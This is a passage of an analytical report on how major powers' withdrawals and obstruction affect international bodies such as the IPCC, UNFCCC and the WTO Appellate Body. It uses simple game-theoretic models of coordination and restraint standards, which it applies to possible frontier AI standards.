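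A few bodies on the list do issue technical methods as part of broader work. Governments use IPCC guidelines to count their greenhouse gas emissions, and an IPCC session report (2026) records work on a further methodology for carbon removal and storage. The International Union for Conservation of Nature maintains the criteria that biologists use to classify threatened species. The United States can keep using both methods after it leaves, but it gives up its say in how they change.

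The departures have had a small financial effect compared with unpaid contributions. The Center for Global Development compared the list of departures with US spending on 160 international organisations in 2023. The 22 that the United States has left, including the WHO and UNESCO, had received $648 million, or 4% of the total. Without the WHO and UNESCO, the share is under 1%. US funding commitments to the ten largest recipients other than NATO fell from about $11.1 billion in the 2023 fiscal year to $4.3 billion in 2025, a drop about ten times what the 22 had received.

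For individual bodies, it is hard to separate the effect of a member leaving from the effect of its earlier unpaid dues. The International Renewable Energy Agency has a 22% shortfall in its operating budget, according to one unnamed source in Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026). The agency has stopped hiring senior staff. But the United States had failed to pay $5 million in dues for 2025 before it announced that it would leave.

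The climate convention is in a different position because Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation, promised to cover the American share of its core budget, according to Reporter.gr's *Οι χώρες συμφώνησαν σε αύξηση 10% του προϋπολογισμού του ΟΗΕ*, a Greek account of a Reuters story. That share is 22% of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027. The budget was already tight when members agreed it in mid-2025, six months before the US announcement. Daily Maverick's *A small UNFCCC budget fight signals a big climate justice crisis* (2025) reports that it covers 74% of the convention's core work. The US withdrawal does not formally take effect until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations notice *United States of America* (2026).

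The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions and had no such cushion. Its annual budget is about $9 million, and its trust fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because it lost US money, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya* reports that the United States gave it an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden and nothing in the first half of 2025. By the 2026 climate talks in Bonn, the panel had received only 19% of that year's approved budget, the Pacific news agency PINA reported. It has considered moving meetings online and cutting translation. Its chair, Jim Skea, expected the money to last through the current round of reports except in the worst scenarios.

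### Whether open defiance does the most damage

The United States and China have both publicly refused court rulings, over matters of war and territory. New disputes kept coming in both cases, even though public refusal seems like the most serious thing a government can do to a court. To work, a body needs inputs such as cases or proposals, people to decide them, money and permission to start. Both objectors withdrew their own consent, and China also withheld money and an arbitrator, but the rules let others supply what was missing.

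A member can do a lot to obstruct a body without defying any of its decisions, as happened at the IPCC in 2026. At a meeting in Addis Ababa that October, most members wanted the next major reports ready for the 2028 UN climate summit. Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia were among those that wanted more time. taz's *Verhandlungen über IPCC-Bericht* describes how talks ran on until some delegations from smaller countries had to go home, and the session ended with neither a timetable nor a budget. The countries asking for more time said they wanted to protect scientific rigour and include more work from developing countries, which may well be true, but the effect on the panel was the same.

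IPCC members approved the 2027 budget on 4 December, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), but they still had no publication date for the panel's main report. The timetable dispute had lasted more than three years, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*, so the American departure did not cause it. Countries that stayed in the panel had delayed its main report in a way that the United States no longer could after leaving.

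This suggests that control over a body's inputs matters more than disobedience to its outputs, but courts may be a poor guide to standards bodies. In December 1986, six months after the Nicaragua judgment, judges at the same court drew a border between Burkina Faso and Mali, and both countries accepted it. The border was useful to them whatever the United States did about the contras. Many technical standards, however, benefit a company only if its customers and suppliers follow them too. When a country with a very large market rejects such a standard, firms elsewhere have less reason to use it, and they may stop sending engineers to the committee that wrote it.

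In that situation, disobedience itself cuts off the inputs, and ignoring a single standard could hurt the body more than years of unpaid dues. In a milder version of the same problem, the United States ended its general consent to the court's jurisdiction because of the Nicaragua case, which it expected to lose. The objection is strongest when each user needs the others to use the standard too, and weaker when a standard is useful on its own. A sound test for contaminated food, for example, would help any country that wanted safer food.

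## How the WTO Appellate Body was paralysed

The United States was able to empty the WTO's Appellate Body because the voting rules let any government block an appointment, even though they made rulings almost impossible to block.

### Two opposite voting rules

Before the WTO opened in 1995, governments settled trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. A government that lost a case could veto the panel's report, and governments regularly did. In 1988 the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, argued that a party with a veto was "both judge and jury in its own case", but that without vetoes, a panel's reading of the treaty could impose obligations a government had never accepted (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*).

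The negotiators who designed the WTO removed governments' veto over dispute reports. The Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all the members, now adopts reports almost automatically, because it can reject one only if every member agrees. In return for giving up the veto, governments gained the right to appeal.

The same committee appoints the Appellate Body's judges (officially its "members") by ordinary consensus, so a single formal objection can block an appointment. Judges serve for four years and can serve a second term only if the committee agrees again. The rules require the committee to fill vacancies as they arise, but they contain no fallback if it fails to, and nobody else can appoint judges. In the South China Sea case, by contrast, the president of another court filled the seats that China left empty.

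Each appeal needs three judges, so a government could stop all future appeals by objecting to every appointment and waiting for the sitting judges' terms to run out, even though it could not block a ruling.

### From seven judges to none

American discontent began long before the block. Lamp traces it to the early 2000s, particularly to rulings on trade remedies, the extra duties that governments put on unfairly cheap or subsidised imports. The United States complied with such rulings as narrowly as it could, so other governments had to bring the same complaints again. It also declined to nominate some of its own judges for second terms.

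In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in, but it accepted a successor. The first Trump administration blocked all appointments, so every seat that became vacant stayed empty.

| Date | Departure | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico) ends his second term | 6 |
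| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim (South Korea) resigns | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium) ends his second term | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius) ends his first term, and the United States blocks another | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States) end their second terms | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Hong Zhao (China) ends her first term | 0 |

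For more than a year before December 2019, the same three people had to hear every new appeal. Zhao was then the only judge for almost a year and could not hear appeals alone.

Most of the WTO's members have repeatedly asked to start selecting new judges. Guatemala presented the 69th request in November 2023 on behalf of 130 members, according to *The WTO and the Appellate Body* (Opportimes, 2023). The United States blocked the selection for the 100th time on 25 September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026). Colombia presented the 102nd request on 24 November 2026 on behalf of 132 of the 166 members, and the United States again refused. More than 25 members spoke in support of Colombia's proposal, according to *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (WTO, 2026).

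### Appeals into the void

The paralysis can also keep panel reports from taking effect. The Dispute Settlement Body normally adopts a panel report within 60 days of its circulation to members, but if a party appeals first, adoption has to wait until the appeal is over. With no judges, an appeal can end only if the parties settle or withdraw it. Until then, the losing government has no duty to comply, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate with tariffs of its own.

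Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". In practice it gives any losing party the veto that governments gave up in 1995.

In February 2026, the United States appealed a ruling in case DS623 to the Appellate Body, which had no judges because the United States was blocking their appointment. China had brought the case against the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidises clean energy and gives a bonus tax credit to projects with enough American-made content. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) reports that a panel found on 30 January that the bonus credits violated the WTO's agreements on trade in goods, investment measures and subsidies. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) notes that the United States blocked the request for new judges for the 95th time at a meeting that February.

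The number of these appeals has grown slowly. Appeals in 25 disputes were pending at the end of 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), including some that governments had filed before the quorum ran out. By April 2025, losing parties had appealed 32 panel rulings into the void. They have since appealed at least two more, the rulings on American tax credits and European steel duties, bringing the total to at least 34 by February 2026.

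Some supporters of the Appellate Body have also appealed "into the void", meaning to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases. In October 2025, a panel ruled that EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel broke the subsidies agreement, and in November both the EU and Indonesia appealed. Kanth reports that the EU had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join the interim arrangement that some members set up in 2020, which could have heard their appeals. China, which belongs to that arrangement, also appealed into the void in 2021 after losing a complaint about American duties on solar panels.

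An appeal is weak evidence of bad faith, because appealing was normal long before the paralysis. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) cites a count by the trade lawyer Petros Mavroidis that governments had appealed about 90% of the last 105 panel reports. An appeal now leads to an indefinite delay instead of a decision within months.

Some governments negotiate instead. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the Dispute Settlement Body to delay adopting a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles while they seek a settlement. The report still helps them, because both sides can see how independent experts interpreted the law. But if the talks fail, the loser can block the report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case, so the winner has less bargaining power than it would have had before 2019.

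The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, rejects the claim that the whole system has stopped. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) quotes her calling it the "most frustrating myth", though she concedes that a losing government can block a judgment by appealing to the paralysed Appellate Body. Members still raise complaints in committees, negotiate and ask for panels. Between the start of the paralysis and October 2026, they brought 55 new disputes, including 13 in 2025, up from ten in 2024, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

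Governments brought nearly 24 disputes a year to the WTO in its first 25 years, compared with about eight a year since. The WTO numbers disputes in order, and a Brazilian complaint of 2026 is number 646, so subtracting the 55 recent cases leaves about 590 for the earlier period. The paralysis is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the pandemic and the spread of tariffs outside WTO rules also changed what governments thought worth litigating. Still, a fall in new cases can be an early warning that a body is losing its users.

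Brazil's complaint shows why a government might still bring a case. Brazil is challenging American duties of 25% and 12.5%, which together cover about $9.3 billion of its exports a year, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). The United States blocked the request for a panel on 24 November, but a defendant can do that only once, so Brazil will get its panel if it asks again in December. If Brazil wins, the United States can appeal to the paralysed Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case. Brazil would then have a legal opinion in its favour to use in negotiations, but no right to retaliate.

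### The argument that the tribunal exceeded its mandate

Successive American governments have blamed the Appellate Body's own conduct. Their argument, which can be called the overreach explanation, has four steps.

1. Members gave the Appellate Body a narrow job, to decide points of law within 90 days without adding to or reducing anyone's rights and obligations.
2. The Appellate Body repeatedly went beyond that job.
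3. The members could have corrected it, and did not.
4. A government that objected had no effective remedy left except to withhold its consent to new judges.

The WTO treaty text limits the power of panels and the Appellate Body to make new rules. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2026) argues that these limits preserve democratic control by protecting the United States from rules that Congress has not approved. But the treaty also asks panels and the Appellate Body to clarify its provisions, and no clear line separates clarifying a vague rule from making a new one.

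The United States counts 56 breaches by the Appellate Body between 2000 and 2019. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) lists five types of American complaint: that the Appellate Body missed its 90-day deadline, let judges finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer, reviewed the meaning of members' domestic laws, and claimed that its reports should count as precedent.

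The longest fight was over "zeroing", a way to calculate anti-dumping duties. A country charges these duties when a foreign firm sells a product there for less than in the firm's home market. Suppose a firm sells a machine for $100 at home and exports two, one for $90 and the other for $110. The average export price equals the home price, so there is no dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the $10 shortfall on the first machine but treats the $10 surplus on the second as zero. It then finds $10 of dumping on $200 of exports and can charge a duty of 5%.

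The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States relied on a clause in the anti-dumping agreement that requires panels to accept a national authority's reading of the text if it is one of several permissible readings. The judges held that the agreement, properly interpreted, allowed only one reading on zeroing, which made the clause almost useless to a defendant.

The American complaint has some support from arbitrators with no reason to please Washington. Pahis analyses the appeal they heard under the interim arrangement in a 2022 dispute over European frozen fries in Colombia. The arbitrators departed from the Appellate Body's approach to that clause, on grounds consistent with earlier American arguments. This makes the charge more than a pretext, but it doesn't prove that the Appellate Body had exceeded its mandate, since lawyers can disagree in good faith about a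 hard text.

The third step is true, and the United States is partly to blame for it. Under the WTO's founding treaty, only the members can adopt binding interpretations, by a three-quarters majority. Lamp finds that they have not adopted one in 30 years. Under GATT, a government only had to reject a panel's reading. Now it has to draft an alternative, take it through a WTO council and persuade nearly all the other members. By custom, they may also ask for a concession in return, even if the interpretation would only restore the original bargain.

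Negotiators made this difficult on purpose. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, recalled wanting to be certain that developing countries could not use WTO decisions to unwind the agreements. He said the United States and some of its allies had the provisions drafted so that nobody could use them. American officials' fear of such decisions was therefore part of the reason WTO members lacked a safeguard that might have corrected the zeroing rulings.

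That also weakens the fourth step. The United States spent years litigating, complying grudgingly and blocking the appointment of judges, and Lamp asks why it did not put the same effort into changing the interpretations it opposed. It might well have failed, because many members liked the zeroing rulings. But if most members agreed with the judges, the complaint is more that the United States was in the minority than that the Appellate Body had escaped the members' control.

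### The argument that the United States no longer accepts constraint

The rival account, which can be called the China explanation, starts from American interests.

1. The United States supported binding rulings in the 1990s because it expected to gain more from them than it lost.
2. China joined in 2001 and became a major industrial power, with state support for its firms that WTO rules did little to restrain.
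3. Rulings then limited the duties and subsidies that the United States wanted to use in response.
4. The United States would therefore reject any tribunal that could bind it, however carefully members wrote its mandate.

American officials come close to stating the second step. dpa-AFX's *WTO Is Ineffective And Dysfunctional, Says USTR* (2026) reports on an article by Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who wrote that the WTO had been "of no use" during the first "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that he blames for crushing American manufacturing. He added that the United States was now setting its own course and would act alone where necessary.

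A 2011 ruling illustrates the third step. The Appellate Body held that state ownership alone does not make a Chinese company a "public body", whose support for other firms can be a subsidy. The complaining government has to show that the company exercises governmental authority. That made it harder for the United States to put duties on goods whose makers had bought cheap steel from state-owned companies or borrowed cheaply from state-owned banks.

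China's rise may have made the rulings harder for the United States to accept, but it cannot have started the dispute. American anger over trade remedies was growing before China's exports reached their later scale, and the main zeroing complaints against the United States came from Canada, the EU, Japan and Mexico.

### What Biden, the security rulings and the failed reforms add

President Biden's officials opposed the request for new judges, as President Trump's had, and for similar reasons. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Trump's first term, had argued that members tried to win through lawsuits what they could not win in negotiations. Katherine Tai, Biden's trade representative, wanted dispute settlement to support negotiations instead of stifling them, according to *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, an article from the Canadian think tank IISD. The article accepts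 that governments may sometimes have used litigation as Lighthizer described.

This continuity is a strong reason to reject the simpler theory that the block came from one president's hostility to international organisations. It helps less in choosing between the two main explanations, because under either one a Democratic government would keep the block.

GATT lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in certain situations, such as war. The United States holds that each government decides for itself when this exception applies. In *U.S. Statements at the November 22, 2017, DSB Meeting* (2017), American officials described national security issues as political when they addressed Qatar's complaint against the United Arab Emirates.

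In December 2022 panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs, and over a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry a "China" label. The Biden administration rejected the findings, kept the tariffs and appealed the following month to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the appeals. The United States has since asked WTO members to adopt an interpretation that would let each government alone decide when the security exception applies. Naidu warns that this could put much industrial policy beyond challenge.

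Panels issued the rulings three years after the Appellate Body had stopped work, so the rulings cannot have caused the block. But they show that the United States objects to more than the conduct of one set of appeal judges. A reformed Appellate Body that met every deadline could still hear a case about security tariffs, which the United States says no WTO tribunal may decide. That fits the fourth step of the China explanation. But Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained about the metal tariffs as well as China did, so the United States was refusing to be constrained in general, and China can be only part of the reason.

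The reform talks are the most direct test of whether the United States objected only to overreach, since a government with only that objection should welcome rules against it. The United States rejected a draft decision that David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, produced in October 2019, although it addressed the American complaints almost one by one. The draft restated the 90-day deadline, limited how long judges could stay on after their terms, and confirmed that they should not give unnecessary opinions, review domestic law as if it were WTO law, or create binding precedent.

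The United States replied that most of this was already in the rules and that the judges had ignored it. It said members first had to explain why, or the same thing would happen again. The reply is reasonable, but the United States did not offer a text that it would have accepted. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by two long-standing observers of the WTO, records that the American paper of July 2023 on dispute settlement reform contained no proposals.

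Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, ran informal talks from February 2023 and produced a longer draft, of more than 50 pages, a year later. Lamp describes its main answer to overreach, a working group in which members could discuss the judges' legal interpretations. The group could suggest that members adopt their own interpretation, or recommend that future panels not treat the judges' interpretation as persuasive. The draft left the hardest question, what kind of appeal there should be, for later. Molina reportedly lost his post days before ministers met in Abu Dhabi in February 2024, and members missed their end-of-year deadline for a working system.

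By then, the United States and disagreements among the other members over what needed reform were both obstacles. According to Trade β Blog, members agreed only on making disputes more accessible to developing countries, and even that agreement was incomplete. When ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, they spent a day discussing WTO reform but reached no meaningful outcome, so the Appellate Body stayed empty. They also failed to agree on an American proposal for a permanent ban on digital tariffs. The WTO's General Council met that autumn and made no decisions on reform either, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

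In April 2026 USTR went beyond asking for better rules and said members should first consider whether a reformed system was possible at all. The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body has since held information sessions, including one on 27 October about making panel reports final, with no appeal. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) reports that the United States cautioned the chair that month against any future report summarising members' views.

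Overreach by the Appellate Body therefore better explains how the conflict began, while American unwillingness to accept constraint better explains why it has lasted. An offer to make panel reports final, with no appeal, would test this further, because it would abolish the tribunal the United States objects to but keep rulings that bind the losing side. If the United States refused that too, the Appellate Body's conduct could no longer be the main reason for the conflict continuing.

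### Appointing judges by majority vote

The request for new judges has 132 sponsors, far more than the 84 votes needed for a majority if all 166 members took part. That also exceeds the 125 needed for a three-quarters majority, although a government that sponsors a proposal knowing it will fail might not vote for it.

The WTO's founding treaty lets members decide by majority vote when they cannot reach consensus, but this does not extend to the Dispute Settlement Body, which must appoint judges by consensus under the disputes agreement. Some trade lawyers propose that the same governments meet as the General Council, where a majority vote is allowed, and vote on the judges there. They argue that the duty to fill vacancies is binding and that one government should not be able to make all the others breach it.

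Opponents reply that a specific rule on who appoints judges, and how, should prevail over a general rule on voting. While this remains disputed, any government that lost an appeal could claim that the new judges had no right to decide it.

A successful vote would still let judges hear the stalled appeals, including those filed by the United States. The Dispute Settlement Body would adopt the results automatically, and a winner could then ask for permission to retaliate. The interim arrangement cannot do this because it covers only governments that have agreed to use it.

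Members have held back from outvoting the United States on judges mainly because they value their own veto. Trade β Blog lists consensus among the few things on which they broadly agree. If they outvoted the United States, they could also outvote India on investment or African countries on farm subsidies. A December 1991 draft of the founding treaty made majority voting the normal way to make decisions, but negotiators then added the hurdles that Stoler described.

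The other worry is how the United States would react. It already treats the Appellate Body's past rulings as illegitimate, and would be even more hostile to judges appointed over its objection. It could ignore their rulings, stop paying its WTO dues or leave the organisation. Retaliating would help a small exporting country little, because taxing American goods would hurt its own economy and might provoke more tariffs. The interim arrangement also makes appointing judges by vote less attractive, since governments that want a working appeal process among themselves can have one without a vote.

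## When rejecting a standard pays

Most standards bodies, unlike the WTO's Appellate Body, can keep working when one major power objects, so a rejection hurts them only if users stop following the standard. Whether users stop, and whether the objector benefits, depends largely on what each party gains when the others comply.

### Coordination standards

A coordination standard is one that each party gains by following as long as the others follow it too. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early 1900s, crews came from Philadelphia, Washington and New York to help, but most of them stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants (Büthe and Mattli 2010, *Standards for global markets*). Once cities share a hose coupling, none has a reason to switch secretly to another.

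Parties struggle to agree on a common standard because each usually prefers its own. Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that states' conflicts over international communications have mostly been about this choice. He describes states as choosing between points on the "Pareto frontier", the set of arrangements in which nobody can gain more without someone else losing. Bargaining power settles such a choice, since more information cannot. Before the 1970s, states shared out radio frequencies with little conflict because they mainly wanted to avoid interference. New technologies then changed their interests and their power, and they began to dispute who got which frequencies.

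Krasner also found areas with no common rules, such as international radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). In these areas, states disagreed about basic principles and a few had most of the power, so those few did as they pleased. A country with a satellite can photograph its neighbour without the neighbour's help, whereas two countries that transmit on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals.

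### An invented example with two blocs

As an invented example, suppose bloc A has 60% of the world market for a product, bloc B has 40%, and each has its own standard. Compatibility is worth one point to a bloc for each percent of the market it can reach. Using its own standard also gives each bloc some extra value, h, such as licence income, security or independence, and h can differ between the blocs.

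| Outcome | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 100 + A's h | 100 |
| Both use B's standard | 100 | 100 + B's h |
| Each uses its own | 60 + A's h | 40 + B's h |

If A keeps its own standard, B gets 100 points by adopting it and 40 plus h by refusing, so B refuses only if its h exceeds 60. If B keeps its own standard, A gets 100 points by adopting it and 60 plus h by refusing, so A refuses once its h exceeds 40. A's threshold is lower because it is the larger bloc and already has most of the market.

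If both blocs value their home standard at 20, either would rather adopt the other's standard than split. If both value it at 50, A refuses B's standard but B still accepts A's. If an international body had chosen B's standard, both blocs would then use A's instead, so the body would lose its users in both blocs but the field would not split. A split is unavoidable only when B values its home standard above 60 and A values its own above 40.

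Even when neither bloc strongly prefers its own standard, the two still have to settle on one. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* compares two ways to do this in a simple economic model. The parties can negotiate before anyone makes an irreversible choice, as in a standards committee, or one party can commit to a standard and hope the rest follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard. A major power that rejects a committee's choice has to rely on others adopting the standard it prefers, and they may already have committed to a different one.

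### What raises or lowers the chance of a split

A government may value a home standard because it keeps foreign products out. In 1986, at the request of Japan's new ski industry, a Japanese safety association adopted a design standard that no foreign manufacturer met. According to Büthe and Mattli, the stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. A government may also want to rely less on other countries' technology. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation on ISO, argues that setting standards can help a country achieve this technological sovereignty.

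Security fears can turn a mild preference for a home standard into a refusal. Suppose B values its own standard at 25 points, below its threshold of 60 for splitting off. Its government then suspects that A's spies can exploit a weakness in A's standard, and avoiding that risk is worth another 40 points. B now values its own standard at 65 points, so it splits off, even though neither standard has changed.

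The same fears can also reduce B's gain from adopting A's standard. If A bars B's firms from half of its market on security grounds, B reaches only 70% of the world by adopting A's standard, and its threshold for refusing falls from 60 to 30. A country that shuts out a rival's companies therefore gives that rival a reason to reject its standards.

Side payments, by contrast, make rejection less attractive. Suppose A values its own standard at 50 and B values its own at 70. If they split, each gets 110 points. If both use A's standard, A gets 150 and B gets 100, so A could transfer between 10 and 40 points to B and both would be better off than after a split. B's participation is worth 40 points to A, so B's threshold rises from 60 to 100 if A is willing to hand over the whole gain. A's threshold also rises to 100, because access to A's market is worth 60 points to B. The payment could be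 cheap patent licences, a long transition period or the right to host the committee's secretariat.

Payments are less useful against security fears. A payment does not remove a suspected weakness, and a government that expects its rival to cut it off one day will not much trust a promise of future licence fees. Letting B's engineers inspect the design may do more to keep B from rejecting the standard.

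The example also leaves out the cost of switching. There are good reasons to standardise electrical plugs, including safety, but Büthe and Mattli point out that it would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually a new outlet in every wall of many countries. If switching takes 70 points from B, adopting A's standard leaves it with only 30, and it refuses even when its h is zero. A body therefore has its best chance of agreement before countries have built much on their own versions. This is a reason to work on frontier AI standards early, when developers have less old equipment to replace, though the science is also less settled then.

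*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes adapters as one route to compatibility, alongside negotiation, following a leader and letting each user choose separately. With adapters, everyone loses less by refusing a standard. If an adapter recovers half the compatibility that B loses by staying apart, B's threshold falls from 60 to 30. A split then becomes more likely but matters less, just as differences between plugs matter little to a traveller with an adapter.

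An industry can stay with an established standard even when a better one is available. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, call this "excess inertia". In their model, it can happen when firms have incomplete information, but not when they want the same thing and know everything relevant. A firm that would gladly switch with the others may keep the old standard because it is unsure whether they will switch. A major power that rejects an old standard has to convince users that others will switch too, which is harder than showing that its own version is better.

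### Market size does not decide what a standard contains

In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards experts at manufacturing firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and received 1,385 responses. Large majorities in both the United States and Europe expected more standards to come from international bodies. But only 52% of experts at American firms thought that standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 93% at European firms. This conflicts with the two-bloc example, which suggests that a large economy should be satisfied with most international standards because it can do without the ones it dislikes.

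American firms also reported more often than European firms that the first proposals for ISO and IEC standards differed from their existing practices. The United States and Europe had similar economic power, so power alone does not explain the gap. Büthe and Mattli attribute it to how each side organises its standards work at home. European countries usually have one national body, which shares information early and presents a single position internationally. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations that sell their own standards and share information mainly with their members.

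This is a good reason not to assume that whoever has the biggest market wrote the standard. It is weaker evidence about who can bear the losses from rejecting one, which was not among the survey's questions. Many American firms disliked the move to international standards but went along with it, partly because countries such as India and Brazil were using those standards in their regulations. Firms that refused would have lost sales there, as B does in the example. The survey is also 25 years old and did not cover China.

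### Restraint standards

A restraint standard is one that each party wants the others to follow but is tempted to break itself. Limits on pollution are the usual example. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, similarly distinguish coordination problems, in which each new user makes a standard more valuable to the rest, from problems in which one party harms others. The second kind has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking the rule, although all would be better off if everyone kept it.

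Suppose two powers can each limit some risky activity. A power that does so loses 6 points, and the added safety is worth 4 points to each power. These numbers are invented too. The table shows one power's total for each combination of choices.

| This power's choice | The other power limits | The other power does not |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | 2 | −2 |
| Does not limit | 4 | 0 |

Each power is 2 points better off if it does not limit itself, whatever the other does. So neither limits itself and both get 0 points, although each would have got 2 if both had done so.

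An objector therefore gains by refusing this kind of standard while the other power complies. With a coordination standard, refusal hurts the objector, as when B stayed apart and lost access to 60% of the market. The outsider's gain also grows as more powers comply. With five such powers, an outsider gets 16 points from the restraint of the other four, who each get only 10. The Kyoto Protocol had this problem, because a country outside it shared in any benefit from lower emissions without paying for the cuts.

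Competition makes rejecting a standard more tempting. If the outsider also takes 3 points' worth of customers from the power that complies, the outsider ends with 7 points and the complying power with −5. Firms in the complying country will then press their government to drop the rule, so one refusal can lead to more.

The two powers may keep complying with a standard if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every year, and each stops complying for good once it catches the other cheating. A power that cheats gets 4 points instead of 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards. Complying is the better choice if a power values next year's points at least half as much as this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, that threshold rises to about 71%, so slow detection can cause an agreement to collapse. This reasoning also depends on next year's choice being like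 this year's, so it fails if a single year of cheating could give one side a permanent lead.

### Drezner's four outcomes

The political scientist Daniel Drezner developed a theory of what happens to international standards when major powers agree or disagree. He defined major powers by market size, because global firms tend to adopt the rules of their largest customer. Only the United States and the EU qualified when he wrote. The internet scholar Milton Mueller summarises the theory's four possible outcomes in Cato Unbound's *Best of the Blogs* (2007).

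| United States and EU | Other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly go along | Harmonised standards, which work worldwide |
| Agree | Refuse | Club standards, set in smaller bodies that the major powers choose |
| Disagree | Form groups of allies around each | Rival standards |
| Disagree | Want many different things | Sham standards, which nobody can enforce |

Rules against money laundering are an example of a club standard. The G7 governments created a small body to write them and then pressed other countries to comply. Mueller uses genetically modified food as an example of rival standards. Sham standards look like rules but are too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect, as the legal scholar Kal Raustiala explains in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007). As an example, Mueller cites Drezner's verdict on Article 19, the free-expression clause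 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

In the two-bloc example, standards are harmonised when at least one bloc is willing to adopt the other's version, and rival standards appear when both refuse. The example has no third countries, so it cannot produce a club standard or show why disagreement sometimes ends in a sham standard instead of rival ones. Drezner argues that a rival standard needs followers, so a government with few allies on a subject may prefer to sign something vague and keep its own national rules.

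Ann Florini, a governance scholar, argues in Cato Unbound (2007) that Drezner badly overstates the role of the great powers and leaves too little room for companies, campaigners and other states. The sardine case supports her to some extent, since Peru used an international standard to defeat the EU. But Peru needed a working tribunal that major powers had created and whose rulings the EU accepted.

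Drezner has since written that truly global economic rules now also need China's agreement. Adding a third major power creates more possible disagreements. His theory also fits coordination standards better than restraint standards. Once the major powers agree on a radio frequency, each has its own reason to use it, but if they agree to limit something each wants to do, they will be tempted to cheat after signing.

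### Four possible standards for frontier AI

A shared test method is mainly a coordination standard. A developer could test a model once and use the result in several countries, and governments could compare models without repeating the work. A government that rejected the method would mostly be giving its own firms extra tests to pass. Car makers already have this problem. American and European regulators helped agree on a common crash-test dummy in 2004, but Büthe and Mattli report that each side kept using its own, so manufacturers had to run at least two sets of tests. A government might still prefer its own AI tests, for instance to keep questions about weapons secret or because its companies' models score well on them.

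A common incident format is also a coordination standard, since reports are easier to combine when they contain the same fields. The duty to file reports is a restraint standard, because every developer would like to learn from its competitors' failures but would rather not publish its own. A country could therefore adopt the format immediately and still file very few reports.

A security requirement for model weights lies between the two types. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers already have a reason to protect them from competitors. Suppose basic protection takes 3 points from a developer but prevents a loss of 5, so the developer will adopt it with or without a standard. Stronger protection takes another 6 points, prevents only 2 more points of loss to the developer, and spares everyone else 10 points of harm. Only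 the stronger protection needs a restraint standard, because adopting it leaves the developer 4 points worse off while others get most of the benefit.

Restraint standards are based on the assumption that each party wants the others to comply, but a government that hopes to steal a rival's model weights would prefer the rival's security to stay weak. It might reject an international security requirement while quietly imposing the same requirement at home.

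A limit on training, such as a cap on the computing power developers may use for one model, is the clearest restraint standard of the four. It could delay a country's best products and perhaps its weapons. A country that ignored the limit might gain a lead over those that kept to it.

| Possible standard | Main type | What an objector gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test method | Coordination | Control over the tests, at the price of duplicate testing |
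| Incident format | Coordination, but reporting is restraint | Very little from the format, more from keeping its failures private |
| Security for model weights | Mixed | Lower costs, and possibly easier spying |
| Limit on training | Restraint | Faster development while others hold back |

### Where the two types run together

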